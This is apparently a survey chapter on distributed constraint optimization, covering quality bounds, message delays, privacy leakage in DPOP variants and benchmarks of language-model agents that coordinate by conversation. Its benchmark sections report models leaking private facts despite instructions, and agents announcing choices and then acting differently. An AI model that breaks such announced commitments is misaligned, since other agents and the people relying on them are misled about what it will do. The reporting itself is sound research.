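Checking every group of k agents is wasteful if the agents in most groups share few constraints. In *Asynchronous Algorithms for Approximate Distributed Constraint Optimization with Quality Bounds*, Kiekintveld, Yin and colleagues (2010) form groups by distance instead. Each agent is the center of a group containing every agent within t steps of it in the constraint graph. In the records example, the deletion agent shares a rule with each of the others, so its group at distance 1 contains all four agents. That group can switch from (2,3,4,4) to the best plan, which no group of three can do.

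Vinyals, Shieh and colleagues (2011), in *Quality guarantees for region optimal DCOP algorithms*, generalized both ideas. A region is any collection of groups, and a plan is region-optimal if no change within a single group improves it. For non-negative rewards and no hard constraints, the plan is worth at least this fraction of the best:

c / (g − u)

Here g is the number of groups. Every constraint lies entirely inside at least c of them and entirely outside at least u. In one example with six agents and six groups, c and u are both 2, so the guarantee is 2/(6 − 2), or one half. The bound for k-optimal plans is the special case where the groups are all the sets of k agents.

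The choice of groups also determines how much work the agents do. Vinyals and colleagues compared four rules on simulated networks of 100 agents, each with four neighbors on average. Some networks were random, while others had a few hubs with many connections.

| Rule for forming groups | Largest group, random | Largest group, hubs | Groups per agent, random | Groups per agent, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
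| Five connected agents | 5 | 5 | 167 | 11,366 |
| Distance 1 | 10 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance 2 | 38 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest distance that keeps the group to five | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The distance-2 groups produced by far the worst plans because the agents couldn't finish optimizing such large groups in the time allowed. The capped groups did best overall when computation was relatively slow. When it was fast, their final plans were about as good as those of the distance-1 and five-agent groups. So when time is limited, a method with a better theoretical guarantee doesn't always produce a better plan.

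### A broken rule doesn't prove a conflict

None of these search methods can prove that a problem has no valid plan. MGM can stop at (2,3,3,3) with one broken rule although five valid plans exist. If the regulator requires deletion by day 2, no valid plan exists, and MGM can stop at (1,2,2,2), also with one broken rule. In both cases, the agents know only that a rule is broken and that no agent can improve the plan alone.

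If ADOPT returns a plan with a total cost above 10 in this example, no valid plan exists, because ADOPT has proved that no plan has a lower total. The same total from MGM shows only that this plan is invalid. Restarting MGM from other random choices may find a valid plan, which would prove that the duties are compatible, but even a hundred failed restarts would not prove that they conflict. Local search alone therefore never gives agents grounds to ask a principal to waive a duty.

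### Late and lost messages

MGM and DSA normally run in rounds, and each agent waits for messages from all its neighbors before computing again. One slow message therefore delays a whole round. A lost message can leave two agents waiting for each other forever, as it can in ADOPT.

Rachmut and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the communication-aware DCOP, which adds a delay and a probability of loss to each link between agents. Their agents compute whenever a message arrives, using the latest value received from each neighbor. This lets the search continue, but MGM no longer guarantees that the total cost never rises. For instance, the deletion agent might move to day 4 because it hasn't heard that the invoice agent has moved to another day.

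In their simulations, worse communication could lead to better plans. An agent acting on old information sometimes makes a move it would otherwise have rejected, which can move the search away from a poor plan. An earlier paper by the same team, *Latency-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2021), found that delays helped only "up to some extent". The benefit also depends on the agents not carrying out any plan until the search ends. If the deletion agent deletes the records as soon as it picks a day, the search can't undo a mistake.

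The team also designed LAMDLS, which keeps MGM's guarantee when messages are late. The agents take numbered colors so that no two neighbors share one, and each agent acts once its neighbors with lower colors have finished. In the records example, the deletion agent could take color 1, the report and invoice agents color 2, and the audit agent color 3. The report and invoice agents can act simultaneously because they share no rule. The cost never rises, and the search ends at a 1-optimal plan. A lost message can still block the search, so the agents would have to send several copies and assume that at least one arrives.

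LAMDLS-2 extends this method to pairs. In *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2024), the same team compared it with MGM-2 on random problems with 50 agents. The final costs were similar, but LAMDLS-2 usually reached them faster, and delays slowed it down less. On dense problems, it was faster with the longest delays than MGM-2 was with none. The tests covered late messages but not lost ones. A 2-optimal search would still stop at (2,3,4,4).

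### Applications and actual use

Researchers have written many practical problems as DCOPs. Fioretto and colleagues describe the following examples, among others.

| Problem | Who or what each agent represents | What it chooses | Rules and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduling | In one version, an event | A time slot, or not to hold the event | Events that need the same person or room can't overlap |
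| Smart homes | A household | When its devices run | The car battery must be charged on time; electricity costs more at some hours |
| Mobile sensor teams | A sensor | Where to move next | Every target needs enough coverage |
| Evacuation | A group of evacuees | A shelter | Shelters have limited space; some groups need medical care |
| Radiotherapy | A patient | Treatment times | Some tumors restrict the schedule; urgent patients should wait less |

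Several of these problems involve something close to an obligation. In a model of police work, officers can leave a task for a new one, but they incur a penalty that depends on the importance of the interrupted task. A model of water management includes agents that represent ecological interests and make no decisions, but whose objectives count toward the total.

These are proposed models, and the survey doesn't report any of them in routine use. Most of the evidence for them comes from simulations, which can miss practical difficulties. In a 2014 experiment, another team ran DCOP algorithms on separate machines connected by a local network, and communication took orders of magnitude longer than researchers typically assumed, according to Rachmut and colleagues.

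Satellite observation has come closer to real use. Zilberstein and Chien described a scheduler for NASA's FAME mission, but in June 2026 its use in orbit was still only planned.

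## How much private information the algorithms reveal

When the four agents in the records example run DPOP, the invoice agent sends the deletion agent the list (0, 0, 0, 4). The deletion agent knows that the invoice can't precede the deletion, so it can infer some of the invoice agent's private costs. If it deletes the records on day 4, the invoice must also go out on day 4, so the cost of invoicing that day is 4. If it deletes them on day 3, the invoice can go out on day 3 or 4, and the lower of the two costs is 0, so the cost for day 3 must be 0. Only the costs for days 1 and 2 remain unknown.

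The report agent can even work out the cost of storage, which involves only the audit and deletion agents. In the audit agent's table, the row for a report on day 2 contains the costs 4, 5 and 6 for a deletion on days 2, 3 and 4. The audit has to be on day 1 in all three cases, so only the deletion day changes along the row, and each extra day of storage must therefore cost 1.

### Four types of privacy

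*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2013) distinguishes four types of information that agents may want to hide.

| Type | What stays hidden | A breach in the records example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent privacy | The existence and identity of agents with which an agent shares no constraint | The invoice agent discovers that there is an audit agent |
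| Topology privacy | Which variables and constraints exist elsewhere | The invoice agent discovers how many other agents share rules with the deletion agent |
| Constraint privacy | The content of constraints that don't involve an agent's own variables | The report agent works out the storage cost |
| Decision privacy | The values that other agents end up with | The invoice agent learns that the audit is on day 1 |

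Suppose a chief executive is scheduling one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a different company. If the journalist learns that the other executive is involved, the journalist may guess that the companies plan to merge, even without knowing anyone's availability. Similarly, just knowing that an airline shares a constraint with an airport can reveal a planned route. Most earlier research considered only constraint privacy.

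### Putting a number on the loss

*Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) proposed a general way to measure privacy. An agent's private information is one of a set of possible states, and every other agent assigns a probability to each state. Privacy is the value the agent places on what the others believe about it, and the loss is that value before the agents exchange messages minus the value afterward. The framework doesn't fix how to value those beliefs, so it can represent a vegetarian who may want the other agents to know about their diet when their own agent is ordering a group lunch.

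Suppose everyone knows that invoicing on any given day costs the invoice agent either 0 or 4. With four days, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states. After the deletion agent reads (0, 0, 0, 4), it knows the costs of days 3 and 4 but not those of days 1 and 2, so four states remain. One measure counts the remaining states and scales the result so that privacy is 1 with all 16 states left and 0 with only one left:

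privacy = (4 − 1) / (16 − 1) = 0.2

The loss is therefore 0.8. But Maheswaran and colleagues compared six measures, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Measure | Privacy with n states left | Loss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states left | (n − 1) / 15 | 0.8 |
| Entropy, the number of yes-or-no questions an observer would still have to ask | log₂(n) / 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a random guess at the state is wrong | (1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/16) | 0.2 |

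The other three measures apply the same ideas to each time slot separately.

The natural baseline is for all the other agents to send their costs to one agent. With N agents, there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of one agent and another that might learn about it. Privacy loss under the baseline is total in N − 1 of these pairs and zero in the rest, so the average loss is 1/N, or 0.25 for the four agents in the example. A distributed algorithm protects privacy better, on average, only if it loses less than this.

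### Simulations of meeting scheduling

Maheswaran and colleagues simulated three assistants scheduling two meetings, one for all three of their users and one for two. The private information was how much each user valued keeping each time slot free. Both distributed algorithms they tested generally lost more privacy than the baseline of 1/3.

In OptAPO, agents start by sending their constraints to all their neighbors. One assistant had both of the others as neighbors, so it revealed everything to them and they revealed everything to it. This exposed four of the six pairs, a loss of 2/3, which later messages could only increase. Synchronous branch and bound lost between 0.45 and 0.9 by every measure except the guessing one. Its agents send costs both up and down a line, which gives every agent more to draw inferences from. When the number of possible valuations rose, the loss increased as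 measured by the number of states left but decreased by the guessing measure.

Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues then tested newer algorithms in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (2005), which appeared the next year as *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization*. The algorithms were ADOPT, DPOP and SynchID, the synchronous iterative deepening algorithm that Modi and colleagues had built for comparison with ADOPT. The tests used seven small scenarios, four with three people and three with four people, so the baselines were 0.33 and 0.25. The researchers varied the number of time slots and of possible valuations, and ran each algorithm ten times for each setting. All the agents knew the constraint graph and the value of every meeting, so only the valuations of time slots were private. To make the comparison fair, the researchers arranged the agents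 in a line for every algorithm.

All three algorithms lost less privacy than the centralized approach when the entropy measure was applied slot by slot. The difference was statistically significant for ADOPT in all seven scenarios and for DPOP in six. Greenstadt and colleagues report that ADOPT and DPOP both lost less than half as much as the centralized baseline, but by their own figures ADOPT lost 0.18 in the first scenario with three valuations, slightly more than half of the baseline's 0.33. SynchID lost 0.22 in that scenario.

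ADOPT revealed less private information than SynchID, which is surprising because it sends more messages. It did so because its agents work asynchronously, so an agent that receives a cost can't always tell how many other agents contributed to it. In SynchID the agent can tell, so it gets an exact equation from each message. A careless implementation can remove ADOPT's advantage. If programmers turn rewards into costs by subtracting each one from the same large number, an agent can count the contributors by rounding the total to a multiple of that number. When agents knew the number of contributors, ADOPT's privacy loss in the same setting rose to 0.28.

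The average also hides large differences between agents. The agent at the top of the line never lost any privacy, and the one at the bottom lost the most. In the records example, the deletion agent sends the others only its chosen day, while the audit and invoice agents must report costs. The centralized approach is unequal in another way, because one agent learns everything. When Greenstadt and colleagues looked only at the agent that learned the most, every distributed algorithm did better than the centralized approach.

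DPOP lost more privacy on a tree than on a line, because agents near the top of a tree receive separate totals from small groups. If the four agents formed a line with the invoice agent at the bottom and the audit agent just above it, the deletion agent would see only the combined costs, (∞, ∞, 5, 6). But the audit agent would receive the list (0, 0, 0, 4) from the invoice agent, although the two share no rule.

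All these figures are lower bounds, because they count only the inferences that the researchers programmed. For DPOP, Greenstadt and colleagues also computed an upper bound in three scenarios. They ran the algorithm on every possible combination of valuations and kept those that would have produced exactly the messages an agent had received. By this measure, DPOP lost about as much privacy as the centralized approach, or more. The computation took several days in 2005 but would take far less time on current hardware. They couldn't do the same for ADOPT, whose messages depend on timing and random starting values, so the study doesn't show how much a determined observer could learn from them.

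### What the measures leave out

The experiments treat every disclosure as equally harmful, whoever receives it. A firm would probably mind much more if a competitor learned its costs than if a colleague did. The experiments also assume that an observer starts with no idea which states are likely, but real observers usually have some background knowledge.

Every agent knew the constraint graph, so the experiments don't measure agent or topology privacy. Knowing the graph also increases the loss of constraint privacy. If the deletion agent didn't know whether other agents were connected to it through the invoice agent, it couldn't be sure whose cost the 4 was. In a longer study, *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006), Maheswaran and his team concluded that decentralization alone doesn't improve privacy, and that agents must also be uncertain about the graph.

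Running time can reveal information too. A search such as ADOPT tends to take longer when constraints are hard to satisfy, so an observer could infer, without reading any messages, that people's calendars are full. Léauté and Faltings built on DPOP partly because its workload doesn't depend on how tight the constraints are.

A principal also can't tell from an average whether a particular fact will stay secret. Faltings, Léauté and Petcu (2008), in *Privacy Guarantees through Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, objected that the standard algorithms could leak any given piece of information in some circumstances.

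### Hiding costs with random numbers

One early remedy was secret sharing, which splits a number into random parts that reveal nothing on their own. For example, an agent could split a cost of 4 into 719 and −715 and give the parts to different agents. *SSDPOP* (Smith, Grosz and Greenstadt, 2007) applied this to DPOP. According to Faltings and colleagues, it removed a major source of privacy loss, but some loss remained.

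P-DPOP keeps DPOP's tables but disguises them with codenames and random numbers. In the records example, suppose each broken rule costs 11, as in earlier sections, because adding a random number to ∞ would still give ∞. The deletion agent picks a codename for its variable, codenames for its four days, and a random number for each day, say 620, 347, 815 and 502 (real ones are much larger). It sends all of this directly to the audit agent over a secure channel.

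The audit agent computes its usual table, adds the matching random number to every entry in each column, and sends the result to the report agent:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 642 | 362 | 827 | 514 |
| z = 2 | 634 | 351 | 820 | 508 |
| z = 3 | 631 | 351 | 816 | 504 |
| z = 4 | 631 | 351 | 816 | 503 |

The real message uses codenames for the deletion days. The report agent can decode them because it also shares a rule with the deletion agent, but any other agent on the path would see only meaningless labels.

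The report agent adds 11 wherever the report wouldn't precede the deletion, then takes the lowest entry in each column. This works because all the entries in a column contain the same random number. The report agent sends (642, 362, 820, 504) to the deletion agent, which subtracts its random numbers and gets (22, 15, 5, 2). Adding the invoice agent's list gives (22, 15, 5, 6), so the deletion agent chooses day 3, as before.

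The report agent can no longer read the storage cost from the second row, because each column has a different random number. It can still compare entries within a column, which it has to do to choose a day. For example, if the deletion is on day 4, it can see that moving the report from day 3 to day 4 saves 1, but it can't tell whether this saving comes from storage or from the audit agent's own preferences.

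P-DPOP leaves the list (0, 0, 0, 4) undisguised, because the deletion agent needs those costs to choose its day, but it makes it harder to tell whose costs they are. The agents build the tree without revealing its shape, so the deletion agent can't be sure that the invoice agent has no other agents below it. They elect the root by passing on the highest identifying number they have seen. Each agent first sends lower, made-up numbers for a random number of rounds, so the root's neighbors can't tell where the highest number came from.

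These protections assume that agents are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the algorithm and don't collude, but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. If the audit agent gave its random numbers to the report agent, the report agent could undo the disguise completely.

Léauté and Faltings measured how much this protection increases running time on random graph-coloring problems. With 22 agents, P-DPOP had a median running time of under 30 seconds. On the larger problems, it was between 10 and 100 times slower than DPOP. The times are estimates for agents on separate machines and leave out communication delays.

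### Stronger protection and its price

In P-DPOP, an agent still learns the choices of the agents above it with which it shares constraints. The variant P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP prevents this by omitting the phase in which agents send their choices down the tree. Instead, each variable becomes the root in turn, and its agent finds a value for it without telling the others. On graph coloring, P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP took between 10 and 1,000 times as long as P-DPOP.

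P²-DPOP also replaces the random numbers with encryption. An agent can work out, in encrypted form, whether at least one of several choices is feasible, but reading the answer requires every agent's key. An agent can't combine two encrypted tables under this scheme, so each agent can have at most one child. The agents have to form a line, which usually makes the tables larger.

| Algorithm | Agent privacy | Topology privacy | Constraint privacy | Decision privacy |
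|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |
| P²-DPOP | Full | Partial | Full | Full |

Even with only three people, P²-DPOP could schedule at most four meetings within the ten-minute limit. Faster computers would allow somewhat more meetings, but the work would still grow exponentially with the width of the line.

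Tassa, Zivan and Grinshpoun (2015), in *Max-Sum Goes Private*, protected larger groups with P-Max-Sum, a private version of Max-Sum, which may miss the best plan. Two agents that share a constraint split every number in Max-Sum's messages into two random parts, and each keeps one. An agent that needs to add up its neighbors' parts receives them encrypted, adds them without decrypting them, and passes on only the total. To find the lowest of several costs, one agent adds the same random number to all of them and shuffles them before another agent decrypts them. The second agent still learns the differences between the costs, which Tassa and colleagues consider harmless.

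The algorithm's estimated running time is about half a second for a graph-coloring problem with 100 agents and about five seconds for scheduling 20 meetings among 90 agents. These estimates come from timing single encryptions and decryptions and counting how many the algorithm needs. Keeping agents' identities secret also requires a trusted coordinator to hand out keys at the start.

P-Max-Sum is vulnerable to collusion. An agent's neighbors encrypt their messages to it with a key that all the other agents have, so the agent needs only one accomplice to read them. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa et al., 2019) addresses this with a version of branch and bound that stays secure as long as a majority of the agents are honest. That may not help in very small groups. For example, if two of three negotiating agents work for the same company and collude, there is no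 honest majority.

*Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy* (2025), which studies another kind of distributed optimization, points out that when agents repeatedly exchange estimates of the solution, all but one of them can collude to learn about the remaining agent's options. It looks for methods that keep each agent's set of feasible options private even if the others have unlimited computing power.

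### What the result itself reveals

No protocol can hide what an agent can infer from its own part of the plan. In the best plan for the records example, the report is on day 2. The report agent knows that the audit must come earlier, so it knows that the audit is on day 1, even if all messages were encrypted. Léauté and Faltings call such information semi-private and exclude it from their guarantees. Agents can't control which solution the algorithm will choose, so Faltings and colleagues argue that agents must accept revealing anything that any possible solution would reveal.

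Agents can infer more if they know that the plan is optimal. For example, the audit agent has a penalty of 3 for auditing on day 1. It can conclude that a later audit would have broken a rule or raised the other agents' combined penalty by at least as much as it lowered the audit agent's, even if it doesn't know who those agents are.

When no valid plan exists, privacy conflicts with the need to explain why. When the deletion deadline was day 2, the minimal conflict set was {y < z, z < x, x ≤ 2}, and no single agent knew all three rules. P²-DPOP could show that the problem is infeasible without revealing the rules, but the principals would then not know which duty to reconsider. The principals need to agree in advance who may see a conflict set, or the agents may have to choose between sending a useless escalation message and breaching confidence.

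### Disclosure in free text

Language-model agents that coordinate by conversation have no fixed format to limit what they disclose. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agents disclosed in 200 simulated negotiations, including one about connecting renewable energy to a power grid. Each negotiation involved three to seven agents, who had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and agree on a proposal. Each agent had private facts that mattered to the task, and none was a deliberate attacker.

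In one version, the instructions specified which facts each agent had to keep secret and the penalty for disclosure. In the other, the agents had to judge for themselves what was private. GPT-5 then read each conversation and decided whether a reader could infer each private fact. It counted hints as partial leaks and verbatim disclosures as full leaks.

| Model | Facts leaked without instructions | Facts leaked despite instructions | Full leaks despite instructions |
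|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Explicit privacy instructions reduced leaks only slightly. Most leaks were hints. In one negotiation, an official's agent was supposed to hide the reason for a tight deadline but mentioned a big new project. The disclosures also rarely led to agreement. Without privacy instructions, even GPT-4, which did best, reached consensus in only 13.5 percent of cases, although every task had a solution.

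Higher leakage generally went with meeting more of a task's requirements, which suggests that keeping information private makes the requirements harder to meet. But GPT-5 generally met the most requirements and leaked the least, so a more capable agent may do better at both. These rates call for caution because GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own, and because the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

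An earlier version of the benchmark, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), suggests that part of the problem is recognizing what is private. The four models it tested misjudged this in 25 to 44 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for people. Models also seem to leak more in conversation. GPT-4o leaked 5.7 percent of private information when it had explicit instructions, but 59.9 percent when it was collaborating with other agents.

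These percentages aren't comparable with the losses in the DCOP simulations. A loss of 0.18 measures how far observers narrowed down a set of numbers, while a leak rate of 25 percent is the share of private facts that a reader could infer. For a fair comparison, both kinds of agent would need the same problem and the same private information.

In DPOP, the invoice agent has to send its costs every time, but its principal can know beforehand exactly what the message will contain. The message cannot include the reason for a cost, such as a cash shortage. An agent writing in free text could reveal less by saying only that day 3 suits it, but it could also mention the cash shortage, and nobody can list in advance everything it might say.

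Observers can combine clues from both numerical messages and open-ended conversation. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes research in which individually harmless contributions added up to a privacy violation. The Valuations of Possible States framework counts this kind of inference for numerical messages, but only because its researchers could list every possible state, which nobody can do for an open-ended conversation.

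Much of the research on language-model agents looks for deliberate attacks. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that such benchmarks measure whether an adversary can extract data, not whether cooperating agents reveal it inadvertently. A defense against attackers may not stop an agent from volunteering a secret to a partner.

Encryption is not yet an easy way to keep agents' conversations private. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) suggest in *AgentLeak* that agents might one day coordinate through encrypted computation without exposing their messages, but they list its overhead among the open problems. Where the task fits a DCOP, a language model could instead translate its principal's duties into a cost table and let ordinary code running P-DPOP exchange the messages. The messages would then contain only codenames and numbers, some of them disguised, though the model would still have to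 get the cost table right.

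## Experiments with language-model agents that coordinate by conversation

Agents in ADOPT, DPOP and the other algorithms follow fixed rules. In several recent experiments, researchers instead give each language-model agent part of a problem, let the agents write messages to one another, and check whether their final answers fit together. No solver helps the agents, and in most of the tests they have to decide how to organize the work.

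### Five problems that always have a solution

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks and gave them five classic problems from distributed computing. In coloring, each agent joins a group that none of its neighbors has joined. In matching, neighbors form pairs until no two neighbors are both unpaired. In vertex cover, the agents choose coordinators so that every pair of neighbors includes at least one, and no coordinator can be removed without breaking this rule. The other two problems are to elect a single leader and to reach consensus on either 0 or 1.

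Each of these problems has a valid joint plan. Coloring is especially easy to satisfy because the number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbors any agent has, so each agent can always find a group that none of its neighbors is using.

At the start, each agent knew the size of the network and the names of its neighbors. In each round it could send each neighbor a message, which arrived in the next round. The agents had four to six rounds for coloring, matching and vertex cover. For the other two problems, they had slightly more than twice the number of rounds a message needs to cross the network. Each agent then gave its final answer, and a run counted as solved only if all the answers fit together. The table shows the percentage of runs that each model solved, for five of the ten models.

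| Model | Consensus | Leader | Matching | Coloring | Vertex cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 73 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 55 | 58 | 40 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 55 | 39 | 50 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 92 | 33 | 22 | 27 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 56 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 38 |

All the agents in a run used the same model, which may explain part of the gap between consensus and coloring. If copies of a model tend to pick 0, they will agree on 0 without discussion, but in coloring a shared tendency to pick group 1 puts neighbors in the same group when they need to be in different ones. The consensus scores may therefore overstate how well the agents coordinate.

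Many of the failed runs came close to a valid solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 96 percent of neighboring pairs in different groups, but it solved only 62 percent of the coloring runs, because a single clash makes a plan invalid. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell steadily as Grötschla and colleagues enlarged the network from 20 to 100 agents, and it was close to zero on every task at 100.

### Missing information and failure to combine it

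An agent can fail because it never received a fact it needed, or because it had all the facts and drew the wrong conclusion. In *SILO-BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They divided the data for 30 tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which had up to 100 rounds to communicate by private message, broadcast or shared files. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number anyone holds, one agent can collect a short summary from each of the others. In the medium-difficulty tasks, such as computing a running total, each agent depends mainly on its neighbors in a line. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer.

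Zhang and colleagues tested three open models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9 percent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 percent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 61 percent with two agents to 18 percent with a hundred, and from 62 percent on the easiest tasks to 12 percent on the hardest.

For comparison, they also gave all the data to a single agent. On the hardest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 80 percent of the two-agent problems alone, but only 41 percent as a pair. On the 50-agent problems, it solved 27 percent alone and none as a group. Dividing the data therefore lowered the scores considerably. But the single agent's score also fell steeply because the amount of data grew with the number of agents, and this explains part of the groups' decline.

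Zhang and colleagues then classified the problems in a set of runs, about half of which were successful. A run could have several problems.

| Problem | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted its answer too early | 37.2% | An agent contacted 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 instead of 114 |
| The agents submitted different answers | 29.9% | 86 of 100 agents agreed on a checksum, while the rest gave 11 other values |
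| An agent had all the data but made an error | 28.6% | An agent answered 619 instead of 620 |

DeepSeek's agents used only 7.5 percent of their available context on average, so lack of memory was probably not the main reason for the early answers. They also sent enough messages for the easier tasks. By the study's measure of message density, a hundred DeepSeek agents exchanged about 1,400 messages per run. Finding the largest number requires only 198 messages, 99 to send the other agents' candidates to one agent and 99 to send back the result.

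Agents that coordinate by conversation have to judge for themselves when they have heard enough, and the agents in these experiments had no reliable way to do so. The classical algorithms have built-in rules for this. In DPOP, a parent waits for a table from every child, and in ADOPT, the root stops only when its threshold equals its upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but reason poorly about the information they gather. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88 percent for partial correctness on the easiest tasks and 62 percent for full success. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer to those tasks counted as partially correct if it was close to the right one, and an agent could get close without having all the data. The errors that agents made after receiving all the data support the conclusion more directly.

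Groups of agents can fail at sorting a list, a task that is trivial for one computer. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one segment of a list and asked the group to put the whole list in order. The agents could broadcast, send private messages or use a shared store. Success fell sharply as the group grew, and the agents had persistent trouble keeping a common record, agreeing on conventions and stopping at the same point. They did substantially better when they exchanged basic facts about the whole problem early and verified the result before committing to it only once.

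### Agents that move at the same time

Agents can also fail when each has enough information and a sensible plan of its own. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, each holds only one fork and none can eat, a situation called deadlock.

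Each run lasted up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran each model 20 or 30 times without letting the agents send messages. They counted a deadlock when the agents held all the forks but no agent had two, or when time ran out before every agent had eaten enough.

| Agents | Deadlocks when all moved at once | Deadlocks when they took turns |
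|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Random choices led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models did, although with so few runs GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from the random result. The models probably deadlocked more often because identical agents in identical positions reason their way to the same move. Taking turns removes this problem, because each agent can see what the previous one did. Claude Opus 4.5 still did badly when taking turns because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. The first column may slightly overstate how often agents deadlocked, since agents that each held one fork could still have put it down at the next step.

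Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions. Letting the agents exchange one round of messages before each move barely helped, and 86.7 percent of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs deadlocked, and with five rounds, one of 20 did. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps made no detectable difference.

A likely explanation is that all the agents announce their plans simultaneously in a single round, so none can respond to a clash before acting. MGM avoids this by having neighbors compare their gains before any of them moves. A larger group can make deadlock less likely. Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10 percent with ten agents, because all ten must then hold one fork each for a deadlock to occur.

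A written rule worked as well as three rounds of discussion. Even-numbered agents were to take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents the left. The agents never deadlocked in 20 runs and ate the same number of meals in every run, which suggests that they followed the rule the same way each time.

### Commitments that agents don't keep

When Gemini's agents had three rounds of discussion, they did what they had announced only 76.2 percent of the time. No run at the dining table ended in deadlock despite this, but such mismatches may cause more trouble when agents have interacting obligations. If the audit agent in the records example announces day 1 and then audits on day 2, a report already scheduled for day 2 breaks a rule.

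In one *AgentsNet* transcript of a coloring run with o4-mini, an agent sent its neighbors the message "PRIORITY: 42" and asked for their numbers. The neighbors worked out that it wanted them to choose in order of priority, a standard method in distributed computing. But the agents never fully agreed on the method, and three of them announced a color group and then chose a different one after hearing what others had picked.

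Agents can reasonably change their choices in response to new information. In asynchronous backtracking they do so constantly, but they report each change to the neighbors it affects, and the search continues until no agent objects. In these experiments, the conversation ends after a fixed number of rounds, so an agent that changes its mind in its final answer leaves the others relying on its earlier promise.

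Outdated refusals cause similar trouble. In a matching run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two neighbors, Kyle and Dorothy, each told the other that they were pairing with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither wrote to the other again, and both ended up without a partner.

Agents also tended to believe what their neighbors told them. In a vertex cover run with four agents, three had worked out that all four were connected to each other. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, wrongly announced that all connections ran through it and that it should be the only coordinator. Two of the others accepted this, although it contradicted what they had already worked out, and the group's answer was wrong. Trust often helped, too. In another run, an agent noticed that two of its neighbors were about to choose the same group and warned them both.

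### Giving the agents an algorithm

Agents that struggle to agree on a method might coordinate better if they are given one. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, with 16 agents on 15 networks, using the *AgentsNet* software. They kept the coloring, matching and vertex cover tasks and added a harder version of each: coloring with only three colors, forming as many pairs as possible, and finding the smallest possible cover.

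The guidance came from two algorithms. In the first, a priority rule, an agent commits to a choice once its higher-priority neighbors have chosen. This rule is fast and always solves the simple versions, but it may miss the best answer to the harder ones. In the second, a backtracking search, agents choose one after another and undo choices that lead to conflicts. This search finds the best answer if it has enough time.

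Rachmut and colleagues varied how much of an algorithm the agents saw. Some agents received only the task. Others received the algorithm's helper functions, either described in plain English or written in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Another group received pseudocode for the main procedure without the helpers, and another received the complete pseudocode. As a benchmark, a Python program ran each algorithm for the same number of rounds without a language model.

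The table gives the average errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models tested. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

| Task | No guidance | Helpers in English | Helpers in pseudocode | Main procedure | Full pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Priority rule** | | | | | |
| Simple coloring | 1.99 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Simple matching | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
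| Simple vertex cover | 2.74 | 2.21 | 3.03 | 2.34 | 3.48 |
| Three colors | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Most pairs | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
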